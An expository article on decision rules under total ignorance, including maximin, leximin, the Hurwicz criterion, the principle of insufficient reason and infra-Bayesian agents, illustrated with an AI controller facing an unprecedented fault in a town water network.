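# Decision rules under total ignorance for AI systems in environments without precedent

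## Choosing without odds or precedent

Decision theory is the study of how people, organisations and machines choose between courses of action, and how they ought to choose. Most of it is about choosers who can assign probabilities to whatever they are unsure of. A smaller branch deals with choosers who can list the ways the world might be but have no grounds for thinking any one of them more likely than another. This condition is called total ignorance, or complete ignorance. Several rules exist for choosing under it, many of them from the mid-twentieth century, and they often lead to different choices.

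Computer scientists face the same problem when they build artificial agents, which are programs that act on their own. In *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, Giang (2012) observes that an economist can declare ignorance by leaving probabilities out of a model, whereas an artificial agent needs a way to represent that it has no information. Giang also warns against filling the gap with assumptions and then acting on them as if they were facts.

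### A fault in a water network

Suppose an AI system runs the pumps and valves of a town's water network. A type of fault occurs that isn't in the operating records or the tests, and the system cannot reach a human operator in time. It has to choose what to do, and one option is to leave everything as it is.

The system has three options. It can leave every pump and valve at its present setting (Hold), run the recovery procedure with the best record in earlier faults (Reuse), or adjust the controls in small steps and watch how the pressure responds (Probe).

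A state is a way the world might be that affects an option's outcome. Here the states describe how the controls respond. In Familiar, they respond as they did in earlier faults. In Shifted, they work in the normal direction, but commands have a larger or smaller effect than they used to. In Reversed, they work in the opposite direction, so a command to raise the pressure lowers it.

A payoff is a number for how good an option's outcome is in a given state. Options form the rows of a decision table, states form the columns, and each cell holds a payoff:

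| Option | Familiar | Shifted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reuse | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Probe | 65 | 70 | 20 |

All nine numbers are invented, on a scale from 0, the worst result the network can suffer, to 100, full service. Hold sends no commands, so the town gets a reduced supply worth 40 in every column. Reuse restores full service if the controls behave as before and does a passable job if their response has shifted. If the controls run backwards, Reuse is disastrous because each correction makes the error larger. Probe loses time in Familiar, adapts best in Shifted, and does some damage in Reversed before the readings show that its steps are going the wrong way.

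*Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) requires the states in the columns of such a table to exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Many different sets of states meet both requirements. The table should include enough features to capture what the choice depends on, but not so many that drawing it up takes more time and effort than the decision is worth. Bradley adds that a feature is only useful if the decision-maker can judge what weight to give it. For instance, the system could split Shifted into fifty degrees of shift, but with the pressure falling and no way to tell one degree from the next, the extra columns probably wouldn't help it choose.

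### Risk, total ignorance and unlisted states

Which option the system should choose depends on what information it has about the states in the table's columns. The easiest case short of certainty is when it has their probabilities, which decision theorists call choice under risk. The standard advice is then to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of the option's payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state.

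In Bradley's example, a traveller can walk or take a bus to an appointment. Walking has a payoff of −1 whatever the traffic. The bus has a payoff of 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the expected payoff of the bus is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so the traveller should take the bus. More generally, if *p* is the probability of heavy traffic, the bus has an expected payoff of 1 − 3*p*, which is higher than that of walking as long as *p* is below two thirds. Under total ignorance, the traveller does not know whether *p* is below two thirds, and so cannot use expected payoffs to choose.

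Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), whose work on the subject goes back to the early 1950s, describe complete ignorance as having no prior information that singles out any state. Gray's teaching slides, *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, list three conditions: the outcome depends on the state, the chooser knows the outcome of every option in every state, and the chooser does not know how likely each state is. The second condition requires a lot of knowledge. A system that is totally ignorant in this sense has no idea which column is the true one, but it still knows that Reuse would be worth exactly 0 if the controls ran backwards.

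Total ignorance also differs from believing that the columns are equally likely. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, recall an illustration with two coins. Extensive testing has shown one coin to be fair, and nobody knows anything about the other. A chooser may assign heads a probability of one half for both coins, but only the first assignment is based on evidence.

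Giang makes the difference precise by defining a state of belief as empty only if every event that is neither certain nor impossible has the same degree of plausibility. No single probability distribution can satisfy this in general. In the water network, suppose Familiar, Shifted and Reversed each have probability *v*. The event "Shifted or Reversed" is also neither certain nor impossible, so it should have probability *v* too. But the probabilities of exclusive events add up, so it has probability 2*v*. Then *v* must be 0, and the probabilities of the three states sum to 0 instead of 1. One can still propose equal probabilities as a policy for choosing, as the principle of insufficient reason does, but the distribution then does more than describe total ignorance.

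Some theorists have long doubted that total ignorance ever occurs. As Svetlova and van Elst recount, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed around 1930 that probabilities can be derived from a person's willingness to bet, whether or not any objective frequencies stand behind them. Whoever takes the bus in Bradley's example behaves *as if* heavy traffic had a probability below two thirds. On this view, everyone who chooses has odds, at least implicitly. The main evidence against it came from Daniel Ellsberg, who found in 1961 that many people prefer gambles with known probabilities to gambles with unknown ones, in a pattern that conflicts with the axioms behind this account. Ellsberg's result counts against the view as a description of people, but it does not show how a machine ought to choose. Someone who holds that a rational agent always has probabilities can reply that Ellsberg's subjects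 made a mistake. However, that critic cannot easily give a reason for the machine to start from one set of odds rather than another, and the rules for total ignorance are meant to fill this gap.

Many real problems lie between risk and total ignorance. An engineer might know only that fewer than one fault in ten reverses the controls. Bradley notes that this sort of partial ignorance is usually called ambiguity. Total ignorance is the limiting case, where even such loose bounds are missing.

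All of this assumes that the list of columns is complete. Suppose the fault has also corrupted the pressure sensors, so the readings Probe relies on are false, and nobody considered this when drawing up the table. The table then lacks a column for this state, and adjusting the probabilities of Familiar, Shifted and Reversed cannot add one. Svetlova and van Elst treat unknown probabilities over a full list and an incomplete list as separate problems with separate literatures. They point out that most attempts to account for real uncertainty relax the assumptions about probabilities but still assume the list is complete, although a surprise is by definition something that was not on the list when the choice was made.

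A decision-maker can at least allow for circumstances missing from the data. In *Data, Cases and States*, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2024) add a placeholder for these "other" circumstances and give it a weight γ, leaving 1 − γ as the degree of confidence in what the data contain. Their framework derives γ from the decision-maker's preferences, because the data cannot show how often something unobserved will happen. The data don't determine the payoffs in the placeholder column either. One suggestion in the draft is to allow any distribution of outcomes that an action has produced so far, which is sensible but rules out results worse than any yet seen.

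Terminology is unsettled. Some philosophers, including Filomeno in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, reserve "total ignorance" for not knowing what the possibilities are, and use "classical ignorance" for knowing all the possibilities but not their odds.

### What "without precedent" can mean

A precedent is an earlier case, in use or in testing, that is similar enough for its results to bear on the present choice. Eichberger and Guerdjikova's theory makes it easy to say when there is no precedent, because it starts from a record of past cases rather than a list of states. Each case consists of an action, the circumstances in which somebody took it, and the outcome. To estimate how often an action leads to a certain outcome in certain circumstances, one divides the number of recorded cases with all three by the number with that action and those circumstances.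 If the record contains no case of that action in those circumstances, the result is zero divided by zero, and the record gives no estimate.

This can happen to an AI system on a familiar task when the conditions change. Suppose the water system has run its recovery procedure many times, always in mild weather, and now has to run it in a hard frost. It has operated in frost before, but only using other procedures, so its record has no case of this procedure in frost. Eichberger and Guerdjikova list several ways of filling such a gap, including using the results of the same action in other circumstances, the results of other actions in the same circumstances, or every result on record. These may give quite different predictions, and the decision-maker has to use its own judgement about which to trust. Some relevant precedent remains, but it supports something more like a range of forecasts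 than a single one.

On a new task, the system may have no record of the action it needs to take. Suppose it has only ever maintained water pressure and must now cut off a contaminated district while supplying the rest of the town. It has never done this in any circumstances, so it has to reason by analogy from things it did for other purposes. In the frost, the system was unsure how the equipment would respond to a procedure it knew well. On a new task it may also be unsure of the payoffs, which leaves some cells of the table blank.

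Finally, the system may meet a condition in the real network that was absent from the developer's tests in a simulator or on a stretch of pipe. If the condition is an extreme value of a quantity the developer recorded, such as a water temperature below any in the tests, a monitoring program can easily notice it. A factor that nobody recorded is much harder to notice. Eichberger and Guerdjikova describe one possible clue, which is that cases that look identical on record turn out differently. The decision-maker may attribute the variation to chance, or may suspect a hidden factor that splits the cases into several kinds. This clue appears only if the hidden factor varied during the tests. If every valve in every test ran the same control software, the results will have been perfectly regular, but that regularity is no evidence of how a valve with different software will behave.

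The fault in the water network is one of these untested conditions. The system has restored pressure before, but the controls always worked in the normal direction, so there was no reason to log the direction. The example stipulates that earlier faults are not precedents for this one, because they were of known kinds and their frequencies do not carry over to a kind that has never occurred. An engineer would probably object that reversed controls must be rare, since nobody has seen them. That is a fair objection to the example as engineering, but it succeeds only if earlier faults are precedents. Anyone who thinks some of the evidence does carry over is no longer dealing with total ignorance and should use what they know.

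### Where dominance gives out

Some choices can be made without probabilities. If one option does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, it dominates the other, and the chooser can rule out the dominated option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, explains that the dominating option has at least one advantage over the other and no disadvantage. Under a more cautious principle, the chooser prefers an option only when it is better in every state.

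Suppose the water system had a fourth option, Crawl, which is Probe with even smaller steps and has payoffs of 60 in Familiar, 65 in Shifted and 20 in Reversed. Probe, with payoffs of 65, 70 and 20, does better in Familiar and Shifted and equally well in Reversed. Probe therefore dominates Crawl, and the system can rule out Crawl without knowing anything about the odds.

Bradley points out that this reasoning holds only if the states are independent of the option chosen, because an option can also matter by making a bad state more likely. Suppose the controls are currently Shifted, and pressure surges from Probe's larger steps tip them into Reversed half the time, while Crawl's steps never do. Probe's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45, and Crawl's is 65, although Probe still looks better column by column. This matters for an AI system that acts on the same equipment whose condition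 it is unsure of. The usual remedy is to redefine the states so that no option can affect which one holds, for example by making "controls that reverse under a surge" a separate state.

In the original table, if Hold, Reuse and Probe don't affect the state, dominance rules out none of them, because each is the best option in one state. Reuse is best in Familiar, with a payoff of 100, Probe in Shifted, with 70, and Hold in Reversed, with 40. The system therefore needs another rule. Gray covers eight in a set of slides and notes that they often conflict. Maximin, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case payoff, picks Hold. Giving the three states equal probabilities picks Reuse. Minimax regret, which chooses the option that could fall least far short of the best one available, picks Probe.

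## Maximin, or judging each option by its worst outcome

The maximin rule compares options only by the lowest payoff in each row of the decision table. If *u*(*o*, *s*) is the payoff of option *o* in state *s*, the rule is to choose the option *o* that maximises min*ₛ* *u*(*o*, *s*), where min*ₛ* is the minimum over all states. In the water network the minima are 40 for Hold, 0 for Reuse and 20 for Probe, so the system should choose Hold and leave the pumps and valves as they are.

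The rule needs no probabilities, only a ranking of the payoffs. An engineer who knows that a burst main is worse than low pressure can apply it without putting numbers on either. Splitting Shifted into fifty columns with the same payoffs wouldn't affect the choice either, because each option's minimum would stay the same.

### Wald's game against nature

Maximin came out of statistics. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, describes an experimenter who has to decide how many observations to make and what to conclude from them. A decision function is a complete plan that specifies, for any observations so far, whether to continue or stop, and which conclusion to act on after stopping. The risk of a plan is the expected loss from wrong conclusions plus the expected cost of the observations. This risk depends on which probability distribution generates the data, and the experimenter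 knows only that the distribution belongs to some class.

In one of Wald's examples, the experimenter must accept or reject a lot of goods in which an unknown proportion *p* is defective. The loss from accepting is zero if *p* is at or below some threshold *p*₀, and *c*₁(*p* − *p*₀) if it is above. The loss from rejecting is *c*₂(*p*₀ − *p*) if *p* is below the threshold, and zero otherwise. Wald calls one plan uniformly better than another if it dominates the other in risk. As with Hold, Reuse and Probe, dominance usually leaves many plans to choose from. The minimax principle then selects the plan whose highest possible risk is lowest. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal, and there is no time for inspection. The loss could be as high as 0.9*c*₁ from accepting but at most 0.1*c*₁ from rejecting, so under this principle the experimenter should reject the lot.

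Maximin applies the same principle to payoffs instead of losses. However, Wald gives a correct decision a loss of zero, so his losses are close to regrets, and minimising the largest regret can lead to a different choice from maximising the lowest payoff.

The book also connects the decision problem with zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. The chooser picks an option, and an opponent, usually called Nature, then picks the state that is worst for the chooser. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, opinions differ on how much Wald's work here depended on John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

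In the water network, it makes no difference who moves first. If Nature did, it would choose Reversed, where the system's best reply yields 40, rather than Familiar, where it yields 100, or Shifted, where it yields 70. The system would then choose Hold and get 40, as before. Wald's theory also allows the system to choose at random between options, but this cannot raise the guarantee because no option yields more than 40 in Reversed.

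The game describes the situation literally only if something in the environment responds to the system, such as an attacker who knows the system's program and has tampered with the controls. Real valves do not fail in response to the system's choice, and total ignorance gives no reason to think the worst column likelier than the others. The game shows what each option guarantees, but not that the guarantee is what a chooser should care about.

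### What the worst case leaves out

Suppose Hold paid only 21 in every state. Maximin would still choose it, because Probe's worst payoff is 20. The system would give up 44 points in Familiar and 49 in Shifted to gain one point in Reversed. Hold would have a higher expected payoff than Probe only if Reversed had a probability of at least about 98 per cent. In the original table, where Hold pays 40, the choice looks less extreme, but Hold still has the highest expected payoff only if Reversed is more likely than not.

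A defender of maximin can correctly object that these comparisons use probabilities, which the system doesn't have. But the system can still see that only a narrow range of probabilities for Reversed would favour Hold at 21. The objection is stronger against the comparison of 44 points with one, if the payoffs merely rank the outcomes. In the water network, though, the payoffs are supposed to measure how good the outcomes are, so a chooser who ignores their sizes discards information.

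Maximin can also fail to choose. If we add a fourth state, Burst, in which the supply main has broken and every option yields 0, then all three minima are 0 and the rule is indifferent between the options. Adding Burst causes this tie even though it gives no reason to prefer one option to another and leaves the other three columns unchanged.

Leximin repairs this. It compares the worst payoffs first, and if they tie, it compares the next worst, and so on up the list. With Burst included, the payoffs in ascending order are:

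| Option | Worst | Second worst | Third worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reuse | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Probe | 0 | 20 | 65 | 70 |

The tie at 0 sends leximin to the second column, where Hold wins again.

The repair is fragile, though. If Probe saved a trickle of water worth 1 in Burst, both maximin and leximin would choose Probe because of one point in a state where almost everything is lost anyway. Unlike maximin, leximin can also change its ranking when someone divides the states differently. Suppose option X yields 0 in one state and 5 in another, while option Y yields 6 and 0. Leximin ranks Y higher because its second-worst payoff is 6, compared with 5 for X. If someone splits the second state into two identical states, X yields 0, 5 and 5, Y yields 6, 0 and 0, and leximin ranks X higher.

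### The Hurwicz rule

One way to make maximin less gloomy is to count the best payoff as well as the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this proposal to a series of short notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951 as discussion papers of the Cowles Commission. He had in mind situations with very sparse evidence. In the formula given by *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), the chooser picks a number *a* between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

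*a* × (best payoff) + (1 − *a*) × (worst payoff).

With *a* = 0 this is maximin, and with *a* = 1 it is maximax, which looks only at the best case.

In the original three-state table, Hold scores 40 whatever *a* is, Reuse scores 100*a*, and Probe scores 70*a* + 20(1 − *a*) = 20 + 50*a*. Hold has the highest score if *a* is below 0.4, and Reuse does if *a* is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4 all three score 40. Probe never has the highest score alone, because the rule uses only its best outcome, 70 in Shifted, and its worst, 20. Its score would be the same if its outcome in Familiar were 20 instead of 65.

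Under total ignorance, the chooser has no basis for setting *a*. The number reflects an attitude to uncertainty, and a developer would have to choose it for an AI system. The state Burst also causes a problem here. At *a* = 0.1, a very cautious setting, the three-state table gives scores of 40, 10 and 25, and the system holds. With Burst included, every worst payoff is 0, so the scores are 4, 10 and 7, and the system runs the recovery procedure (Reuse), which now wins for every *a* above 0. Adding a state in which all the options do equally badly has made a cautious chooser take the risky option. Under maximin, adding such a state can at worst make the chooser indifferent between the options.

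### Maximin over a set of probability distributions

Someone who knows a little about the odds can apply maximin to probability distributions instead of states. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard form of this rule in 1989. The chooser computes each option's expected payoff under every distribution in a set and takes the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004, *When Ignorance is Bliss*). If the set contains one distribution, the rule maximises expected payoff. If it contains every possible distribution, the worst distribution for each option puts all its weight on that option's worst state, and the rule reduces to Wald's.

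Suppose an engineer knows that the controls reverse in at most one fault in ten, but not how the rest divide between Familiar and Shifted. Hold has an expected payoff of 40 under every distribution. The worst distribution for Reuse gives Reversed a probability of 0.1 and Shifted 0.9, for an expected payoff of 54. The worst for Probe gives Reversed 0.1 and Familiar 0.9, for 60.5, so the rule now chooses Probe. If the upper limit on the probability of Reversed is *q*, Probe guarantees an expected payoff of 65 − 45*q*, which exceeds Hold's 40 when *q* is below five ninths. One weak piece of evidence is enough to change the choice from Hold to Probe, so the caution in the original choice came as much from admitting every distribution as from looking at the worst one.

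Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, uses such sets to argue that the Hurwicz rule reduces to maximin. She takes the option that the Hurwicz rule recommends, finds the distribution that is best for it, and mixes this distribution into every member of the original set with weight *a*. That option is also a maximin choice for the mixed set. For any option, the worst expected payoff over the mixed set is at most its Hurwicz score on the original set, because the distribution mixed in may not be the best one for that option. For the recommended option, the two are equal, and its Hurwicz score is the highest.

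With *a* = 0.5 in the water network, the Hurwicz scores are 40 for Hold, 50 for Reuse and 45 for Probe. The best distribution for Reuse gives Familiar a probability of 1, so the mixed set contains all distributions that give Familiar a probability of at least one half. The lowest expected values over that set are 40 for Hold, 50 for Reuse and 42.5 for Probe, so maximin also picks Reuse.

Kosoy offers this as a way for someone who already accepts the Hurwicz rule to express it in terms of maximin, not as a reason to accept the rule. The distinction matters because, in the example, nothing the system knows supports a probability of at least one half for Familiar. The construction imposed this bound because Reuse, the recommended option, does best in Familiar. A different recommended option would have led to a different set.

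### Infra-Bayesian agents

An agent that acts many times may be able to learn which set of distributions to use. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing since 2020, is a theory of agents that learn this way. It is motivated by a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent has a list of possible environments, each of which specifies how likely every observation is, and it shifts probability among them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees hold only if the true environment is on the list. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent and no manageable list could contain an exact description of it.

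People learn without such descriptions. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of someone who burns a hand on a hot stove and stops touching it, while remaining ignorant of nearly everything else. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, likewise describes a few regularities and leaves the rest open. For each action, it gives a set of distributions over what the agent might observe. The agent evaluates its plans under a law by maximin, as if a malevolent deity called Murphy chose the distribution from the set. But it can also assign ordinary probabilities to the laws and learn which of them hold, so it assumes the worst only about what its laws leave open.

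Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. One of their tests has two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. It does so even if the first machine has been paying more, because past rounds give no information about the next one. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one pair of probabilities, and some of these play the first machine. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted ranges would also have played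 the second, so this test does not show that maximin is needed.

Appel and Kosoy work out how quickly an agent can learn when it does not know which law is true. They compare the agent's reward with the best reward that a single action could guarantee under the true law. For the two slot machines, this benchmark is 0.4 per round, or 0.4*T* over *T* rounds. They call the shortfall regret, but minimax regret uses a different benchmark, the best payoff in the actual state. For an agent that repeats an episode of *H* steps in a world with *S* states and *A* actions per state, they prove that some algorithm has a total shortfall over *T* episodes of at most order *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of *T*. Under the new bound, the average shortfall per episode shrinks roughly as 1/√*T*, so running a hundred times as many episodes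 cuts it to about a tenth.

The algorithm gets its forecasts from something like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor who profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts keep violating it. Another bettor profits if the market keeps overestimating the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep winning forever, which limits how long the forecasts can remain badly wrong or too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match the √*T* growth.

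Aryal and colleagues' other main test involves a trap. One of two machines pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying machine also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which machine is better, but maximin for whether the world is safe or risky.

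| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, and exactly as well as one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, however, its caution makes its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The 65 per cent also comes from an almost maximal error, since the misinformed Bayesian gave risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent when 99 per cent of worlds were risky. The designers had told the infra-Bayesian agent that traps of this kind might exist, so the test is evidence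 about unknown odds, not unlisted states. The agent handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time, unlike the √*T* bounds of the theory.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the guarantees that theorists can prove for general environments "pretty weak". One limit concerns irreversible actions. Suppose that in one possible world, going left on the first move brings permanent reward and going right brings permanent loss, while in another world the outcomes are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because it can't learn which world it is in before it moves, and the theory does not address this problem.

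The other limit is that if things keep going better than any of the agent's laws can explain, the proof places almost no constraint on what the agent does next. A low-regret agent has to be ready for whatever Murphy might do to hurt it, but Murphy has no reason to produce unexplained good luck. After such luck, the agent might still touch the hot stove. A broad enough collection of laws would explain most good luck and so close most of these gaps, but nobody has worked out how broad it has to be. This matters in environments without precedent because good surprises there are also likely to be ones that nobody wrote a law for.

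### Declining free information

Maximin has odd implications for whether to gather information. Suppose the water system could run a perfect diagnosis that identifies the true state but lowers the payoff by one point. It could then choose the best option for that state, for a payoff of 99 in Familiar, 69 in Shifted and 39 in Reversed. Maximin rejects the diagnosis because the minimum is 39, one less than Hold guarantees, even though diagnosing would gain the system 59 points in Familiar and 29 in Shifted. If the diagnosis didn't lower the payoff, maximin would be indifferent, because the worst outcome would be in Reversed, where the system would choose Hold anyway.

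With sets of distributions, an agent can even prefer not to receive free information. In Grünwald and Halpern's simplest example, an agent has to predict whether a variable is 0 or 1 and loses one point for a wrong answer. It knows that 1 has a probability of one third, so it predicts 0 and expects to lose a third of a point. It then observes a second variable, without knowing whether or how the two are related. Whichever value it sees, it can no longer exclude any probability for 1, from 0 to 100 per cent. Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. The best guarantee the agent can now get is an expected loss of half a point, by tossing a coin, so the free observation has made it worse off by its own standard.

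The same could happen in the water network. Suppose the probability is known to be 0.9 that the controls are Familiar and 0.1 that they are Reversed, so Reuse has an expected payoff of 90. Then a warning lamp comes into view, and the system has no information about how the lamp relates to the controls. Whether the lamp is on or off, the probability of Reversed given what it shows could be anything, so maximin now recommends Hold, with a payoff of 40. The system would have given up as many as 50 points to keep the lamp covered.

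The mistake is letting the worst distribution change after the observation. No single distribution makes Reversed certain both when the lamp is on and when it is off, because its probability must average 0.1 across the two cases. If the system instead judges whole plans before looking, the plan "run Reuse whatever the lamp shows" guarantees 90, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that no plan using the lamp can guarantee more. They think people often follow this policy sensibly. A doctor distinguishing flu from tuberculosis may know that the patient's neighbourhood is correlated with the disease but not how, and many doctors would ignore the address. Seidenfeld, who made related observations in 2004, argues however that minimax is the wrong standard of optimality.

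A chooser with a single probability distribution never has this problem. By a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, such a chooser never expects to lose by using free information. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the inconsistency in another way. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent takes the payoffs it would have had there and adds them as a fixed amount to its evaluation of what remains. As Aryal and colleagues explain, this keeps its judgement after an observation consistent with its earlier plan. In the lamp case it would go on to run Reuse. The drawback is that the agent's present choice depends on what would have happened in cases that it now knows did not occur.

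### Rawls, Harsanyi and unprecedented deployments

The best-known dispute about maximin comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He argues that they would reason by maximin and so give priority to the worst off. Rawls did not recommend maximin for choices in general, but gave three conditions that make it reasonable: the chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

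The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin makes choices depend on very unlikely disasters. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for a much better one. Maximin recommends the dull job because the plane might crash. Harsanyi thought that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should suppose they are equally likely to be anyone, and choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls can answer the flight example, because the traveller knows that crashes are rare, so the first condition fails. He has more trouble with the general point that a chooser should not give up large gains in every other state to avoid a slightly worse outcome in one.

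The fault in the water network meets the first of Rawls's conditions by stipulation, but many real deployments of AI systems without precedent do not meet it. Engineers often have some evidence about how equipment fails, and a bound as loose as one in ten was enough to change the choice from Hold to Probe.

The condition about small gains is harder to satisfy. If 40 points of reduced supply cover drinking water, hospitals and firefighting, the town might care little about the rest. But then the table is wrong to value full service at two and a half times as much as reduced supply. Suppose the engineer corrects the payoffs so that no outcome of Reuse pays more than 44. Hold then has a higher expected payoff than Reuse whenever the probability of Reversed is above one in eleven, so anyone with moderately cautious odds would choose Hold even without maximin. Maximin is therefore easy to defend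 when the payoffs meet Rawls's second condition, but it makes less difference to the choice. The original payoffs don't meet the condition, so Harsanyi's objection applies to them.

Rawls's last condition fits Reuse well, since running it on reversed controls produces the worst result the network can suffer. It fits Probe less well, because whether some damage, worth 20, is unacceptable depends on what the damage is. The condition also presupposes that the option maximin chooses has a tolerable worst case, which may be the hardest thing to establish in an unprecedented situation. Hold is worth 40 in every column by assumption. In a real network, someone would have to know that leaving the valves alone cannot burst a main, even under a fault no one has seen before. An aircraft in flight has no setting comparable to Hold.

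Maximin suits an AI system that has a fallback with a well-established worst case, little to gain by improving on that fallback, and a real chance of disaster if it tries to do better. A plant controller with a safe shutdown state may be in this position. Most unprecedented deployments probably are not, because people usually deploy a system to gain much more than they could by doing nothing.

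## Insufficient reason, or giving every state the same probability

Under the principle of insufficient reason, the chooser gives every state the same probability when nothing known favours one over another, then takes the option with the highest average payoff. Unlike maximin, this rule uses every payoff in the decision table.

### From urns to total ignorance

The principle began with games of chance. Jacques Bernoulli wrote in 1713 that each ball in an urn is equally likely to come out, because there is no reason for one to come out more readily than another. He assumed that we know how many balls of each colour the urn holds. Laplace made the idea much more general in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. He reduced events to equally possible cases, meaning cases that we are "equally undecided about". The probability of an event is the number of cases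 in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. With a die or an urn, anyone can inspect the symmetry that makes the cases equal. Laplace required only that we be undecided, so his definition also covers questions about which we know nothing.

According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the idea, Laplace never stated the idea as a separate principle. Johannes von Kries did so in 1886 and named it the principle of insufficient reason. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, found that name clumsy and changed it to the principle of indifference, the name many philosophers now use.

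Keynes was also more cautious than Laplace. He held that two alternatives cannot be equally probable if we have any reason to discriminate between them, but that lacking such a reason is not enough to make them equally probable. Suppose an urn holds black balls made of iron and white balls made of tin. If someone draws with a magnet, the difference between the balls strongly affects which one comes out. In an ordinary draw it doesn't, but we know this only because we have judged colour to be irrelevant. Keynes thought that every use of the principle depends on such judgements, and that they are hard to reduce to a rule.

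### Averaging the water network

Gustafsson calls the decision rule based on this principle the Laplace Rule. The chooser gives an equal probability to each state that has none and then maximises expected payoff. If none of the *n* states has a probability, an option's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs divided by *n*.

| Option | Familiar | Shifted | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
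| Hold | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reuse | 100 | 60 | 0 | 53.3 |
| Probe | 65 | 70 | 20 | 51.7 |

The system should therefore run the recovery procedure, which maximin ranked last.

The Laplace Rule avoids several of maximin's faults. A dominated option always has a lower average than the option that dominates it. The state Burst, in which every option scores 0, doesn't affect the ranking. The rule also assigns a sensible value to information. With a perfect diagnosis, the system would get 100, 70 or 40, for an average of 70. This is 16.7 points above the best average without a diagnosis, so the system should be willing to give up as many as 16.7 points for one, whereas under maximin it would give up none.

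However, the rule requires more information about the payoffs than maximin does. An average makes sense only if a gain from 0 to 20 is worth as much as a gain from 40 to 60, whereas maximin needs only a ranking. Small errors in the payoffs can also change which action the rule selects. The payoffs of Reuse sum to 160 and those of Probe to 155, so if the engineers had undervalued Probe by six points in one column, the system would make the wrong choice.

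### Splitting a state

Controls can run backwards for more than one reason. Someone may have crossed the wires, or the valve software may have a sign error. Suppose the developer lists these as two states, and each option pays the same in both. Nothing about the network has changed, but there are now four columns, and each has a probability of one quarter. Hold and Reuse both average 40 and Probe averages 43.75, so the system should choose Probe. With a third cause of reversal in the table, it should choose Hold:

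| Columns for Reversed | Total probability of Reversed | Hold | Reuse | Probe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 40 | 53.3 | 51.7 | Reuse |
| 2 | 1/2 | 40 | 40 | 43.75 | Probe |
| 3 | 3/5 | 40 | 32 | 39 | Hold |

Each extra column for Reversed raises its total probability. If Familiar and Shifted stay equally likely, Reuse has the highest expected payoff when the probability of Reversed is below about 38 per cent, Probe when it is between about 38 and 58 per cent, and Hold when it is higher. A developer who took the columns from a list of fault codes could unintentionally determine the system's choice through the number of codes the list has for reversals.

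Keynes gives a similar example about populations. Someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries has no reason to think a man is more likely to live in Great Britain than in France, or in Ireland than in France. The principle makes all three equally likely, so the man is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the same person also has no reason to think the British Isles more likely than France, so the principle should make those two equally likely.

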